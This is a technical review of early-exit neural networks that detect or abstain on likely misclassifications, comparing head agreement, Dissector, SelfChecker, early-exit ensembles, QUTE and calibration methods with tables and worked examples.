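Very early heads are so weak that they disagree on many pictures the backbone classifies correctly, which raises the false-abstention rate. Heads near the end use almost the same features as the final output and mostly give the same answers, including the wrong ones, and stopping there saves little computation. Aketi and colleagues tried the pair at successive positions in each network, looking for a false-abstention rate of 5% to 10% and a detection rate of 40% to 50%.

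| Dataset | Backbone | Layers with heads |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 7 and 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 12 and 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 9 and 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 31 and 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 15 and 16 |

The heads had to be deeper in the network for harder tasks. In VGG-16 they had to be two layers later for 100 classes than for ten, and in ResNet-18 they had to be three layers later for Tiny ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. Only the VGG-16 heads are in the middle of the network. The ResNet-34 heads are almost at the end, so they have little chance to differ from the final output.

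More recent work on early exits also finds that very early heads contribute little. *AEBNAS* (2025) used an automated search to design networks with exits, and the best design it found had the first exit switched off. Over 80% of that design's predictions could still finish early, mostly at the second exit. A competing method kept the first exit and ran its check on every picture, but only a few pictures stopped there.

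The second setting is k, the number of feature maps on each class's list. When Aketi and colleagues repeatedly doubled k, both the detection rate and the false-abstention rate fell, probably because heads with more information are more accurate and agree more often, whether the final answer is right or wrong. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, going from 64 maps to 128 cut the false-abstention rate from 6.2% to 4.6% but lowered the detection rate by about 5 percentage points. They considered that a drastic loss for a small gain and chose 64.

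Using 128 maps looks better than using 64 when we count pictures. The backbone classifies 9,212 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and 788 wrongly. Reducing false abstentions by 1.6 points therefore recovers about 147 right answers, while reducing detection by 5 points lets through about 39 more errors. Choosing 64 maps only makes sense if a wrong label is more than about four times as bad as a needless abstention. That may be true in medicine or driving, but it is a judgement about harm, which percentages can hide because the two groups differ so much in size.

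The third setting is the confidence threshold for answering early. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the share of the backbone's errors that the system detected from 39.34% to 43.15%, with almost no change in false abstentions and only slightly more computation. However, the detection rate is measured against the backbone's answer, which the system does not always return. The extra 3.8 points are about 30 pictures. On each of them the backbone was wrong and the heads had agreed on a different label, because if they had agreed on the backbone's wrong label, the final output would have confirmed it and the picture would have been mislabeled at either threshold. At 0.8 the system returned the heads' label for these pictures. If that label was sometimes right, the higher threshold replaced some right answers with "no decision", and each of these still counted as a detected error.

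Aketi and colleagues also report that detection gets worse when the threshold is above 0.9. They say this happens because pictures the heads could have classified correctly go on to the later layers and end up as "no decision". This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because raising the threshold only moves pictures from "answer now" to "answer if the final output agrees", which can add abstentions but never remove one. If the detection rate is the share of the backbone's errors that get no label, it should therefore rise or stay level. Either the measurements used a slightly different definition or something else changed between the runs.

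### How many errors the rule catches

These are the results for all five networks. "Correct", "No decision" and "Wrong" are percentages of all test pictures, and the selective risk can be calculated from them.

| Dataset | Backbone | Original error | Correct | No decision | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 7.88% | 86.43% | 9.09% | 4.48% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.76% | 88.77% | 8.07% | 3.16% | 3.4% |
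| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 25.62% | 68.60% | 17.67% | 13.73% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 24.56% | 66.72% | 20.98% | 12.30% | 15.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 43.15% | 41.28% | 42.26% | 16.46% | 28.5% |

With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 9,091 of 10,000 pictures receive a label and 448 of those labels are wrong, so selective risk is 448/9,091, or 4.9%, compared with 7.88% when the backbone labels every picture. The other 909 pictures get no decision. Given a detection rate of 43.98% and a false-abstention rate of 6.10%, about 347 of them would have been labelled wrongly and 562 correctly, so about 62% of the abstentions are unnecessary.

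The reduction in selective risk is surprisingly steady. It lies between 34% and 40% for every network, although the original error rates range from under 6% to over 43%. The cost varies far more, as the two rates behind the abstentions show:

| Dataset | Backbone | Detection rate | False-abstention rate | Ratio | Needless share of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 43.98% | 6.10% | 7.2 | 62% |
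| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44.37% | 5.76% | 7.7 | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 46.40% | 7.70% | 6.0 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 51.04% | 11.19% | 4.6 | 40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 61.85% | 27.39% | 2.3 | 37% |

The system detects the largest share of errors on Tiny ImageNet, even though disagreement between heads is the weakest signal of an error there. A wrong answer is only 2.3 times as likely to be withheld as a right one, compared with more than seven times on CIFAR-10. The detection rate is high because the system abstains on 42% of all Tiny ImageNet pictures. Most of the answers it withholds are wrong, whereas most of those withheld on CIFAR-10 are right despite the stronger signal, because the CIFAR-10 backbones make so few errors.

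The Tiny ImageNet system is hard to recommend. The share of pictures with a correct label falls from 57% to 41%, a fallback has to handle more than 40% of pictures, and more than a quarter of the remaining labels are still wrong. Aketi and colleagues suggest that a deeper backbone might help. A better backbone would make fewer errors anyway, so one would also need to check whether the ratio improved. All five ratios are far below the roughly 30 achieved by the checker that Xiao and colleagues built from several layers, though the networks and datasets differ. A plain MSP threshold also caught more errors at the same false-abstention rate, but saved no computation.

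Early answers seem to cause little of the loss in correct labels. On ResNet-34, the share of correct labels fell by 8.7 points, and false abstentions account for 8.4 of those points. The remaining 0.3 points are probably pictures on which both heads agreed on a wrong label that the later layers would have corrected, minus any on which the heads were right and the backbone was wrong. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, this remainder is under 0.1 points.

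### Training a head to predict trouble

Agreement is an indirect signal. Another option is to train a classifier to recognise pictures that should go to the fallback, and *Know What You Don't Know* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) does this at every layer. Bajpai and Hanawal wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied abstention as a way to make early-exit networks trustworthy, but this overlooks the work from 2020.

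For each training picture, the method averages the probabilities that all the heads give to the true class. It labels the third of the pictures with the lowest averages hard and the rest easy, then trains a single linear layer beside each head to tell the two apart. For a new picture, the system checks the heads in order and abstains if the hardness score at a head exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it answers if the head is confident and moves to the next head if not. At the last head, it abstains if confidence is still too low.

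Because the training labels depend on the true class, a picture can count as hard even if every head confidently agrees on the same wrong answer. In principle, this covers the bird that resembles an airplane, which agreement can't detect. On CIFAR-10, with a MobileNet that was wrong on 7.5% of pictures, the system labeled 95.3% of pictures with an error rate of 4.1%. The VGG-16 with relevant-feature heads, which started from a similar error rate, labeled 90.9% with 4.9% error. The comparison is rough because the backbones differ, and Bajpai and Hanawal assume that a picture's hardness is visible at an intermediate layer, which may be truer for one backbone than the other. Still, it gives some reason to think that agreement between two adjacent heads misses useful information in the intermediate layers.

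### Deliberately altered pictures

Aketi and colleagues also tested adversarial pictures, which someone has altered slightly in order to make the network misclassify them. (They ran a further test on out-of-distribution pictures, with detection rates from 38% to 70%.) The table gives the share of adversarial pictures that received "no decision", depending on whether the attacker took the heads into account:

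| Dataset | Backbone | Attacker ignores the heads | Attacker accounts for the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 38.42% | 57.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44.76% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 37.39% | 28.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 43.49% | 13.95% |

The heads detect adversarial images about as often as ordinary errors, or somewhat less often, when the attacker ignores the heads. If the attacker takes them into account, detection collapses on both ResNets and falls by about a quarter on the CIFAR-100 VGG-16. Both tests altered the images by similar amounts, and Aketi and colleagues note that larger alterations reduce detection further.

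The exception is VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where detection rose to 57%. This isn't evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows about the heads can ignore them, so the best informed attack must do at least as well as the uninformed one if success means getting a wrong label past the system. The higher detection rate suggests that the informed attack was far from the best possible on this network, or that the two tests counted different sets of pictures. The 9.10% on ResNet-18 is a better guide to how well these heads would detect attacks by someone who knows about them.

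## What other ways are there to check the final answer against earlier layers?

Aketi and colleagues compared only the labels from two neighbouring heads, which shows whether the heads disagree but not how strongly. Other researchers have used more layers, or more of the information in each layer. Most of their methods also need the final output, so they run the whole network before deciding whether to trust that output.

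### Support that grows with depth

*DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) is based on the idea that a network should grow more confident as it processes an image it can handle, and should produce confused guesses on one it can't. The system attaches several sub-models, or heads, to the intermediate layers of a trained network and measures how strongly each one supports the final label.

The score uses each sub-model's two highest class probabilities and gives later sub-models more weight. A score with these ingredients can be written as follows. Let ŷ be the final label, pₖ(c) the probability that sub-model k gives to class c, and r the strongest class other than ŷ at that sub-model. The support for ŷ at sub-model k is

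sₖ = pₖ(ŷ) / (pₖ(ŷ) + pₖ(r))

This is above 0.5 when the sub-model also predicts ŷ and below 0.5 when it prefers another class. The validity score is a weighted average of the supports:

V = Σₖ wₖ sₖ / Σₖ wₖ

The system abstains if V falls below a threshold. The weights wₖ can grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially with depth. Here are three invented pictures and three sub-models, with weights of k, ln(k + 1) and eᵏ:

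| Support at sub-models 1, 2, 3 | Equal weights | Logarithmic | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Steady: 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Falling: 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

With equal weights, the rising and falling pictures get the same score. Steeper weights separate them, but a weighted average doesn't measure whether support grows. A picture with constant support of 0.9 at every sub-model would score higher than the rising one in every column. Very steep weights also make the score depend almost entirely on the last sub-model, which is the most likely to repeat the final output's mistakes.

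Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.8935 and a best result of 0.9894, so pictures the network could handle usually scored higher than those it couldn't. They report 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of extra running time per picture. Xiao and colleagues measured 50 milliseconds because they included the time to compute the sub-models' probabilities, which the score requires. They also note that Dissector has no rule for setting the threshold, so each user has to find a threshold for each network and dataset.

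### Comparing a picture with the training pictures

Xiao and colleagues' own system, SelfChecker, finds which class of training pictures a new picture most resembles at each layer, without using trained heads. To prepare, it runs the training pictures through the trained network and stores the features each layer produces for each class. It averages each feature map to one number and drops features that hardly vary.

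It then uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every stored example and averages the curves. For a single feature with value v and n stored examples vᵢ of one class, the density is

f(v) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((v − vᵢ) / h)

where K is the bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a feature took the values 1 and 2 on two cat pictures and 4 and 5 on two dog pictures. A new picture has the value 2.5. With h = 1, the density is 0.24 for cats and 0.07 for dogs, so this layer's vote goes to "cat". Real layers have many features, but the principle is the same.

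Xiao and colleagues give an example with a handwritten 6 that a small network classifies as a 1. The first of its three convolutional layers also matches the picture to the 1s, but the second and third match it to the 6s. SelfChecker calculates the share of layers that support the final label:

δ = (selected layers that vote for ŷ) / (selected layers)

Here δ is 1/3, so the system raises an alarm. The written definition requires δ to be below 0.5 for an alarm, but the published algorithm also raises one at exactly 0.5, so a tie counts against the final label.

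This method needs no heads, but its check is slow because each density is an average over every stored training picture of a class. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training pictures and 16 layers, checking one new picture means evaluating about 640,000 bell curves. The check took an average of 34.98 milliseconds across the ordinary classifiers. On VGG-16 it took about 36 milliseconds, at least 35 times as long as the classification, since the classifier and a second network together needed about 1 millisecond. Xiao and colleagues plan to compute the classes' densities in parallel, which would reduce the delay but not the total work.

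### Which layers should vote?

Some layers mislead, and which ones they are depends on the class. SelfChecker therefore selects a separate set of layers for each label that the network can return. It takes the validation pictures that received that label, tries every possible combination of layers, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of wrong answers with an alarm, FP the number of right answers with an alarm, and FN the number of wrong answers without one.

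A network with L layers has 2ᴸ − 1 combinations of layers for each class. That is 255 for 8 layers, 65,535 for VGG-16's 16 layers, just over a million for a 20-layer ResNet and about 10¹⁵ for a 50-layer network. Although the search happens only once, before deployment, trying every combination is infeasible for deep networks.

The search also relies on few errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest network was wrong on 0.64% of pictures. With 1,000 validation pictures per class, that gives about six errors per class for choosing among 255 combinations, so the winning combination may have been chosen by luck. This may make the method perform worse than it could, but it does not inflate the published results, which come from separate test pictures.

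Xiao and colleagues compared the selected layers with two simpler choices, using VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

| Layers used | Detection rate | False-abstention rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number | 44.80% | 5.14% | 8.7 |
| All | 33.44% | 2.45% | 13.6 |
| Selected | 50.72% | 3.51% | 14.5 |

They conclude that selecting layers matters, and it clearly beats choosing them at random. Compared with using every layer, however, it mostly produces more alarms of about the same quality, since the ratio of the two rates hardly changes.

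SelfChecker's second check, called boosting, contributes more. Before raising an alarm, SelfChecker uses another set of layers to predict a label itself. If that label matches the network's, it cancels the alarm. It can also add an alarm in the opposite case. On Fashion-MNIST with a 20-layer ResNet, boosting cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while correct alarms fell only from 402 to 376. The ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate rose from 16 to 53.

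### How many errors the alarm catches

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten pairs of network and dataset. They compared it with Dissector and with ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. These are the averages:

| Method | Detection rate | False-abstention rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.7% | 57.83% |
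| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 59.30% |
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% |

Dissector caught as many errors as SelfChecker but withheld nearly four times as many right answers. Most of that gap comes from CIFAR-100, where Dissector withheld more than a fifth of the right answers. Dissector's threshold may explain part of the gap, since Xiao and colleagues chose it to maximise F1 on validation pictures. A user who wanted to withhold fewer right answers could move the threshold and accept fewer detections. SelfChecker is less adjustable because the vote share δ can take only a few values when few layers vote. The comparison did not include a plain MSP threshold.

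SelfChecker looks better than agreement between two adjacent heads. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' VGG-16 was wrong on 7.83% of pictures, almost the same error rate as the one Aketi and colleagues used. SelfChecker flagged 49.30% of its wrong predictions and 1.16% of its correct ones, which implies that 95.1% of pictures get a label and 4.2% of those labels are wrong. The two heads labelled 90.9% of pictures, and 4.9% of those labels were wrong. However, the two heads also saved computation, while SelfChecker adds a great deal.

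### Should the system relabel instead of abstaining?

SelfChecker can return its alternative label, which its developers call advice, instead of "no decision". With ten classes, this raised accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy, from 66.79% to 66.16% for VGG-16 and from 69.52% to 68.85% for the ResNet. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to CIFAR-100 having more classes and few validation images for each.

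The alarm counts show how often the advice is right. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's alarms flagged 2,468 wrong answers and 493 right ones out of 10,000. The advice always differs from the network's label, so following it made all 493 right answers wrong. Since the net loss was 67 images, the advice must have corrected about 426 errors, or 17% of the flagged wrong answers. The layers are good at detecting wrong answers but poor at identifying the right ones. A fallback that corrected more than a fifth of the flagged errors and left the right answers unchanged would do better than the advice.

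*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) extends the earlier method, keeping the alarm but replacing the advice. When an alarm occurs, a generative network produces a synthetic picture that resembles the original but looks more like the training data, and the classifier labels that picture instead. On a mixture of ordinary and deliberately altered pictures, this raised accuracy from 49% to 70% on average. Replacing every picture, even without an alarm, reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 mixtures from around 50% to under 30%. The whole procedure takes 68 to 259 milliseconds when an alarm occurs.

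The extension detected 70% of altered pictures on average. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, and Aketi and colleagues' results with ResNets suggest how much can change when an attacker also accounts for the checker. Dissector did much worse in the same tests, detecting between 1% and 77% of altered pictures depending on the dataset and attack. Wang and colleagues had reported an average AUC of 0.9983 for altered pictures, but they may have used different attacks. A detector with a high AUC can also have a low detection rate, because a high AUC means that some threshold would separate the two groups well, and the user may not have chosen that threshold.

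The extension also reports new averages for the alarm: 63.10% detection, 5.77% false abstention and an F1 of 67.92%. These differ from the earlier ones only because the paper adds two networks. One is a small network that classifies just 44% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. The alarm flagged 92% of that network's wrong answers and 48% of its right ones, which makes it nearly useless as a filter, yet its F1 was 80%. Flagging every picture would have given an F1 of 72%. Even a weak alarm can get a high F1 when most answers are wrong, so an average F1 across networks of very different accuracy is a poor guide to which checker is best.

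### Averaging the heads

Dissector and SelfChecker treat the final label as a claim to be checked. Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, instead treat the final output as one prediction among several. They average the probabilities from all the heads and the final output, M outputs in total:

p̄(c) = (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(c)

The system returns the class with the highest average, which may differ from the backbone's label. It can abstain when the average is too evenly spread, as measured by its entropy.

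An early-exit ensemble needs only one network and one run. An ordinary ensemble needs several separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random. On three medical imaging datasets, Qendro and colleagues found that the early-exit ensemble gave better-calibrated probabilities than either of these methods and raised accuracy by up to 2% over a single model.

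*Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles* (Campbell, Qendro and colleagues, 2022) applied early-exit ensembles to recordings of heart and brain activity. With VGG-16 and five outputs, the early-exit ensemble had 26 million weights and took 12 milliseconds per run, compared with 119 million weights and 63 milliseconds for five separate networks. It also classified slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.847, against 0.838 for the separate networks and 0.809 for the plain backbone.

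Better calibration does not guarantee better abstention, which depends on how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. *High Frequency EEG Artifact Detection with Uncertainty via Early Exit Paradigm* (Qendro, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) compares an early-exit ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout for detecting disturbances in brain recordings. With both methods, the average entropy of wrong predictions was about 1.9 times that of right ones (0.53 against 0.28 for the ensemble, and 0.46 against 0.24 for dropout). The paper treats the ensemble's higher entropy on wrong predictions as an advantage, but its entropy was also higher on right predictions. The ensemble has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.1 times as long as a single model, compared with 5.2 times for dropout.

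### Undecided heads and opposed heads

The entropy of the average does not reveal why the average is uncertain. It can be split into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the mean entropy of the individual outputs, which is high when each is undecided. The second is their disagreement. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

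KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) log(p(c) / q(c))

The split follows from expanding the logarithm. The terms with log pᵢ add up to minus the mean entropy, and the terms with log p̄ add up to the entropy of the average. Campbell and colleagues use the same divergence between each output and the average to measure an ensemble's diversity.

Take two heads and two classes, with entropy in bits:

| Heads | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
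|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Confident and opposed | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One undecided, one confident | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.745, 0.255 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The first two pairs have the same average, so a rule based only on the average can't distinguish them. Both should get "no decision", but perhaps for different reasons. If every head has low confidence, the picture itself may be ambiguous, and a larger model may do no better. If the heads give different labels with high confidence, the picture may have a clear label that this network can't identify reliably, and a larger model might help.

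The evidence for choosing the fallback this way is discouraging. Researchers call uncertainty in the data aleatoric and uncertainty in the model epistemic, and often estimate them with mean entropy and disagreement, respectively. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) review several studies in which such estimates were entangled, and conclude that current methods can't reliably separate the two kinds in classification. Using heads adds another difficulty. In the third row, the heads don't conflict over the label, but disagreement is above zero because one of them is weaker. The confusion score has the same flaw.

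### Moving the early exits to the end

Averaging works badly if some heads are much weaker than the others. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024; ICML 2025) attached two simple heads to a small ResNet for CIFAR-10. The heads' accuracies were 0.602 and 0.707, against 0.84 for the final output. Early-exit ensembles strengthen the heads with extra layers, but in this network that added 397,000 weights, compared with 8,200 for QUTE. Ghanathe and Wilton designed QUTE for microcontrollers, which may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory.

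QUTE uses early exits only during training, and for each one it adds an extra output block after the network's last layer. Before every training batch, it copies the weights of a small layer in each early exit into the matching output block. The rest of the network learns to work with an output block that processes the last layer's features the way the early exit processes its own. After training, the designers remove the early exits and the original output, and the system averages the extra blocks' outputs.

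Early exits are used because smaller networks were less overconfident on corrupted pictures, such as ones with fog, blur or noise. Ghanathe and Wilton compared ResNets of four sizes. All were right on only 20% to 27% of corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.43 for the largest and between 0.25 and 0.28 for the others. The smallest network's average confidence fell more than the largest's in fog (30% against 11%) but less with noise (7% against 13%). QUTE's confidence fell by 25% in fog and 20% with noise, so it responded well to both.

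Their main test asks whether a device can notice that its accuracy has dropped, perhaps because its lens has fogged up. The system averages its confidence over the last 100 predictions and raises an alert when the average is too low. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better:

| Corrupted data | Plain network | Early-exit ensemble | QUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
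| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Spoken commands | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

QUTE matches or beats the larger ensemble here. When Ghanathe and Wilton trained the same design without copying weights, detection fell by 15% on average, so the early exits contribute more than just extra outputs.

An alert about the last 100 pictures could prompt an engineer to clean the lens, but it doesn't identify which of them the classifier should abstain on, and some may have correct labels. In telling right from wrong answers one at a time, on a mixture of clean and corrupted data, QUTE had an AUROC of 0.87 on digits, against 0.75 for the plain network. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much smaller, 0.86 against 0.84, and Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.87. QUTE was also less accurate than the early-exit ensemble on Tiny ImageNet, and its probabilities were worse, so its advantages seem mostly limited to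 very small networks.

QUTE can't abstain early, because every picture has to pass through the whole network before reaching any of its output blocks. It also doesn't compare the final answer with an earlier one for the same picture. The early exits influenced its weights, but they no longer exist when it classifies a picture.

### What each check requires

| Method | What it reads | What someone must train | Whole network must run? |
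|---|---|---|---|
| Dissector | Sub-models' support for the final label | Sub-models on a finished backbone | Yes |
| SelfChecker | Features of selected layers | No new network, but it needs stored densities and a layer search | Yes |
| Early-exit ensemble | Probabilities of all heads and the final output | Backbone and heads together | Yes, for the full average |
| QUTE | Extra output blocks after the last layer | Backbone, early exits and output blocks together | Yes |

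Dissector and SelfChecker suit a network that is already in use because they leave its predictions unchanged, while early-exit ensembles and QUTE require training a new network. SelfChecker runs too slowly for many devices. For a new network, an early-exit ensemble is the simplest choice if there is memory to spare, and QUTE is the simplest if there isn't.

Only averaging adapts easily to stopping early. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023) takes a weighted average of the predictions from the heads run so far, which adds almost no computation because the system already needed those predictions to decide whether to continue. Allingham and Nalisnick (2022), in *A Product of Experts Approach to Early-Exit Ensembles*, apply early stopping to ensembles of separate models, and multiply the models' distributions instead of averaging them. Each distribution allows only a limited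 range of values, so adding a model can narrow the combined range but never widen it, and the system stops once the range is small enough.

Within a single network, stopping early weakens the check. At the second head, the average contains two closely related predictions. At the first head, where stopping would save the most computation, the average contains only one prediction, so disagreement is zero by definition and the system can use only that head's own confidence.

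## Can a single head's confidence be trusted to answer or abstain early?

High confidence at a head is a fairly good reason to answer, though the answer is less likely to be correct than the confidence score implies. Low confidence is a poor reason to abstain because it has two possible causes. If a head gives "horse" a probability of 0.40, the image may be one that no head can classify, or the head may just be too early in the network to recognise a horse.

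### Answer, continue or abstain

At every head, the system can answer with the head's label, continue to the next head or abstain. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, an abstention costs a, and running the layers up to the next head costs c. If pₖ is the probability that head k's label is right, the lowest expected cost from head k onwards is

Vₖ = min{ 1 − pₖ, a, c + E[Vₖ₊₁] }

The three terms are the losses from answering, abstaining and continuing. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of decision without the option to abstain. They work backwards from the last stage because the best choice at any stage depends on both the immediate loss and the loss expected later.

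At the final output the third term disappears, and the system should abstain when 1 − p is greater than a. A well-calibrated confidence is all it needs. At an earlier head, it also needs to know what the later layers would make of the picture. Take a network with one head, a = 0.30 and c = 0.02, and two pictures on which the head's label has a 50% chance of being right:

| | Horse from a rare viewpoint | Ambiguous picture |
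|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final label is right | 95% | 50% |
| Cost of answering now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of abstaining now | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cost of continuing | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 |

The system should continue with the horse and abstain on the ambiguous picture, although the head is equally unsure of both. Abstaining early on the ambiguous picture saves only 0.02, while abstaining early on the horse loses 0.23. If the system can't distinguish the two kinds of picture, early abstention is worthwhile only when the probability that the picture is ambiguous is above 92%.

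Low confidence at an early head usually means "continue", because the backbone may still get the picture right. In the VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues tested on Tiny ImageNet, the first head was right on 24% of pictures and the final output on 59%. But every output was wrong on 25% of the pictures, and abstaining early on those would have lost no correct answers. To tell them apart from the rest, a system generally needs a second signal besides the early head's confidence.

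A very low confidence score can be enough to justify abstaining early. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) gave each language model in a sequence two thresholds on one confidence score. The model answers if its score is above the upper threshold, abstains if it is below the lower one, and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. Compared with abstaining only at the last model, early abstention cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, and raised the abstention rate by 4.1%.

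The small models, however, could reliably anticipate only some of the large model's abstentions. In one example from Zellinger and colleagues, the small models catch a fifth of the questions on which the large model would abstain, and a fifth of their early abstentions are mistaken. Even the smallest of these models is a complete network, whereas an early head in an image classifier uses features that later layers have yet to refine. A single head's confidence score may therefore be a weaker guide to whether the full classifier would abstain.

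### Overconfident heads

A head can also be overconfident. If it assigns 0.95 confidence to labels that are right only 75% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 lets images exit before reaching later layers that might have corrected the errors. The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images in each bin.

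In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues corrected the confidence of the heads in a trained MSDNet without retraining it. Training gives a head's last layer one set of weights, although many slightly different sets would fit the data about as well. The researchers approximated these alternatives with a bell curve around the trained weights (a Laplace approximation), drew random sets of weights from it and averaged the resulting probabilities.

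Suppose a head scores "horse" 3 points higher than "deer". With only these two classes, the softmax gives "horse" a probability of 0.95. If alternative weights give a lead of either 0 or 6, the probabilities are 0.50 and almost 1, and their average is 0.75. The scores from the alternative weights differ most on pictures with unusual features, so averaging lowers confidence most on those pictures.

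The second part of the remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant T before the softmax:

p(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σₖ exp(z(k)/T)

A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a T below 1 concentrates it. Meronen and colleagues chose a separate T for each head on validation data. Finally, they averaged each head's prediction with those of the earlier heads, giving more weight to the heads that need more computation. The table shows their smallest networks, averaged over a range of computing budgets:

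| | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MSDNet | 0.182 | 69.25% | 0.019 | 68.15% |
| Laplace and temperature | 0.073 | 69.06% | 0.015 | 68.10% |
| Averaging heads | 0.080 | 69.97% | 0.055 | 68.27% |
| All three | 0.017 | 69.84% | 0.052 | 68.31% |

On CIFAR-100 the combination removes nine-tenths of the calibration error. On ImageNet the original network was already well calibrated, and averaging made it worse.

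The researchers also used the corrected confidence only to choose the exits, keeping the original heads' labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 still rose, so part of the gain came from better decisions about which images to send on to later heads. Lower confidence alone can't explain this, because the thresholds were set on validation data to meet a computing budget and would have fallen along with the confidence. The corrected heads must have ranked the images better. The experiments tested only whether to answer or continue, not whether to abstain.

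### Calibrated confidence that cannot rank

Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Here are two invented heads, each right on 600 of 1,000 pictures:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1 |

Head A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which pictures to accept, because every threshold accepts all of them or none. Head B is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 0.97 accepts all 600 right answers and no wrong ones. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues give a simpler case in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2026). If two classes are equally common, a head that outputs 0.5 for every picture is calibrated in the weakest sense, because its output matches the overall frequency of each class.

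They also found that worse calibration went with better performance in some real networks. When they multiplied the temperatures of the heads in a calibrated MSDNet on CIFAR-100 by 0.3, the heads became overconfident, but the network achieved higher accuracy for the same computation. This is possible because temperature can change how pictures rank by confidence. In one of their examples, two pictures have confidences of 0.45 and 0.40. The first has a close second choice at 0.40, while the second picture's three other classes are all at 0.20. At a temperature of 0.3, the confidences become 0.59 and 0.77, so the second picture ranks higher.

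Kubaty and colleagues propose a different target for each head. The network should stop if the current head is right, or if neither it nor any later head is right:

| Current head | Later heads | Target | Best action if abstention is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Stop | Answer |
| Wrong | At least one right | Continue | Continue |
| Wrong | All wrong | Stop | Abstain |

A small network at each head learns to predict this target from the top five class probabilities and the values that earlier heads gave those classes. A ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet, using a quarter of the full computation, reached 48.2% accuracy originally, 48.9% after temperature scaling and 50.7% with the new target. Kubaty and colleagues also trained the same kind of small network to predict only whether the current head was right. That version was far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 against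 0.26 for the new target, but its accuracy was only 49.1%. This suggests that predicting whether later layers can help improves exit decisions more than predicting only whether the current answer is right.

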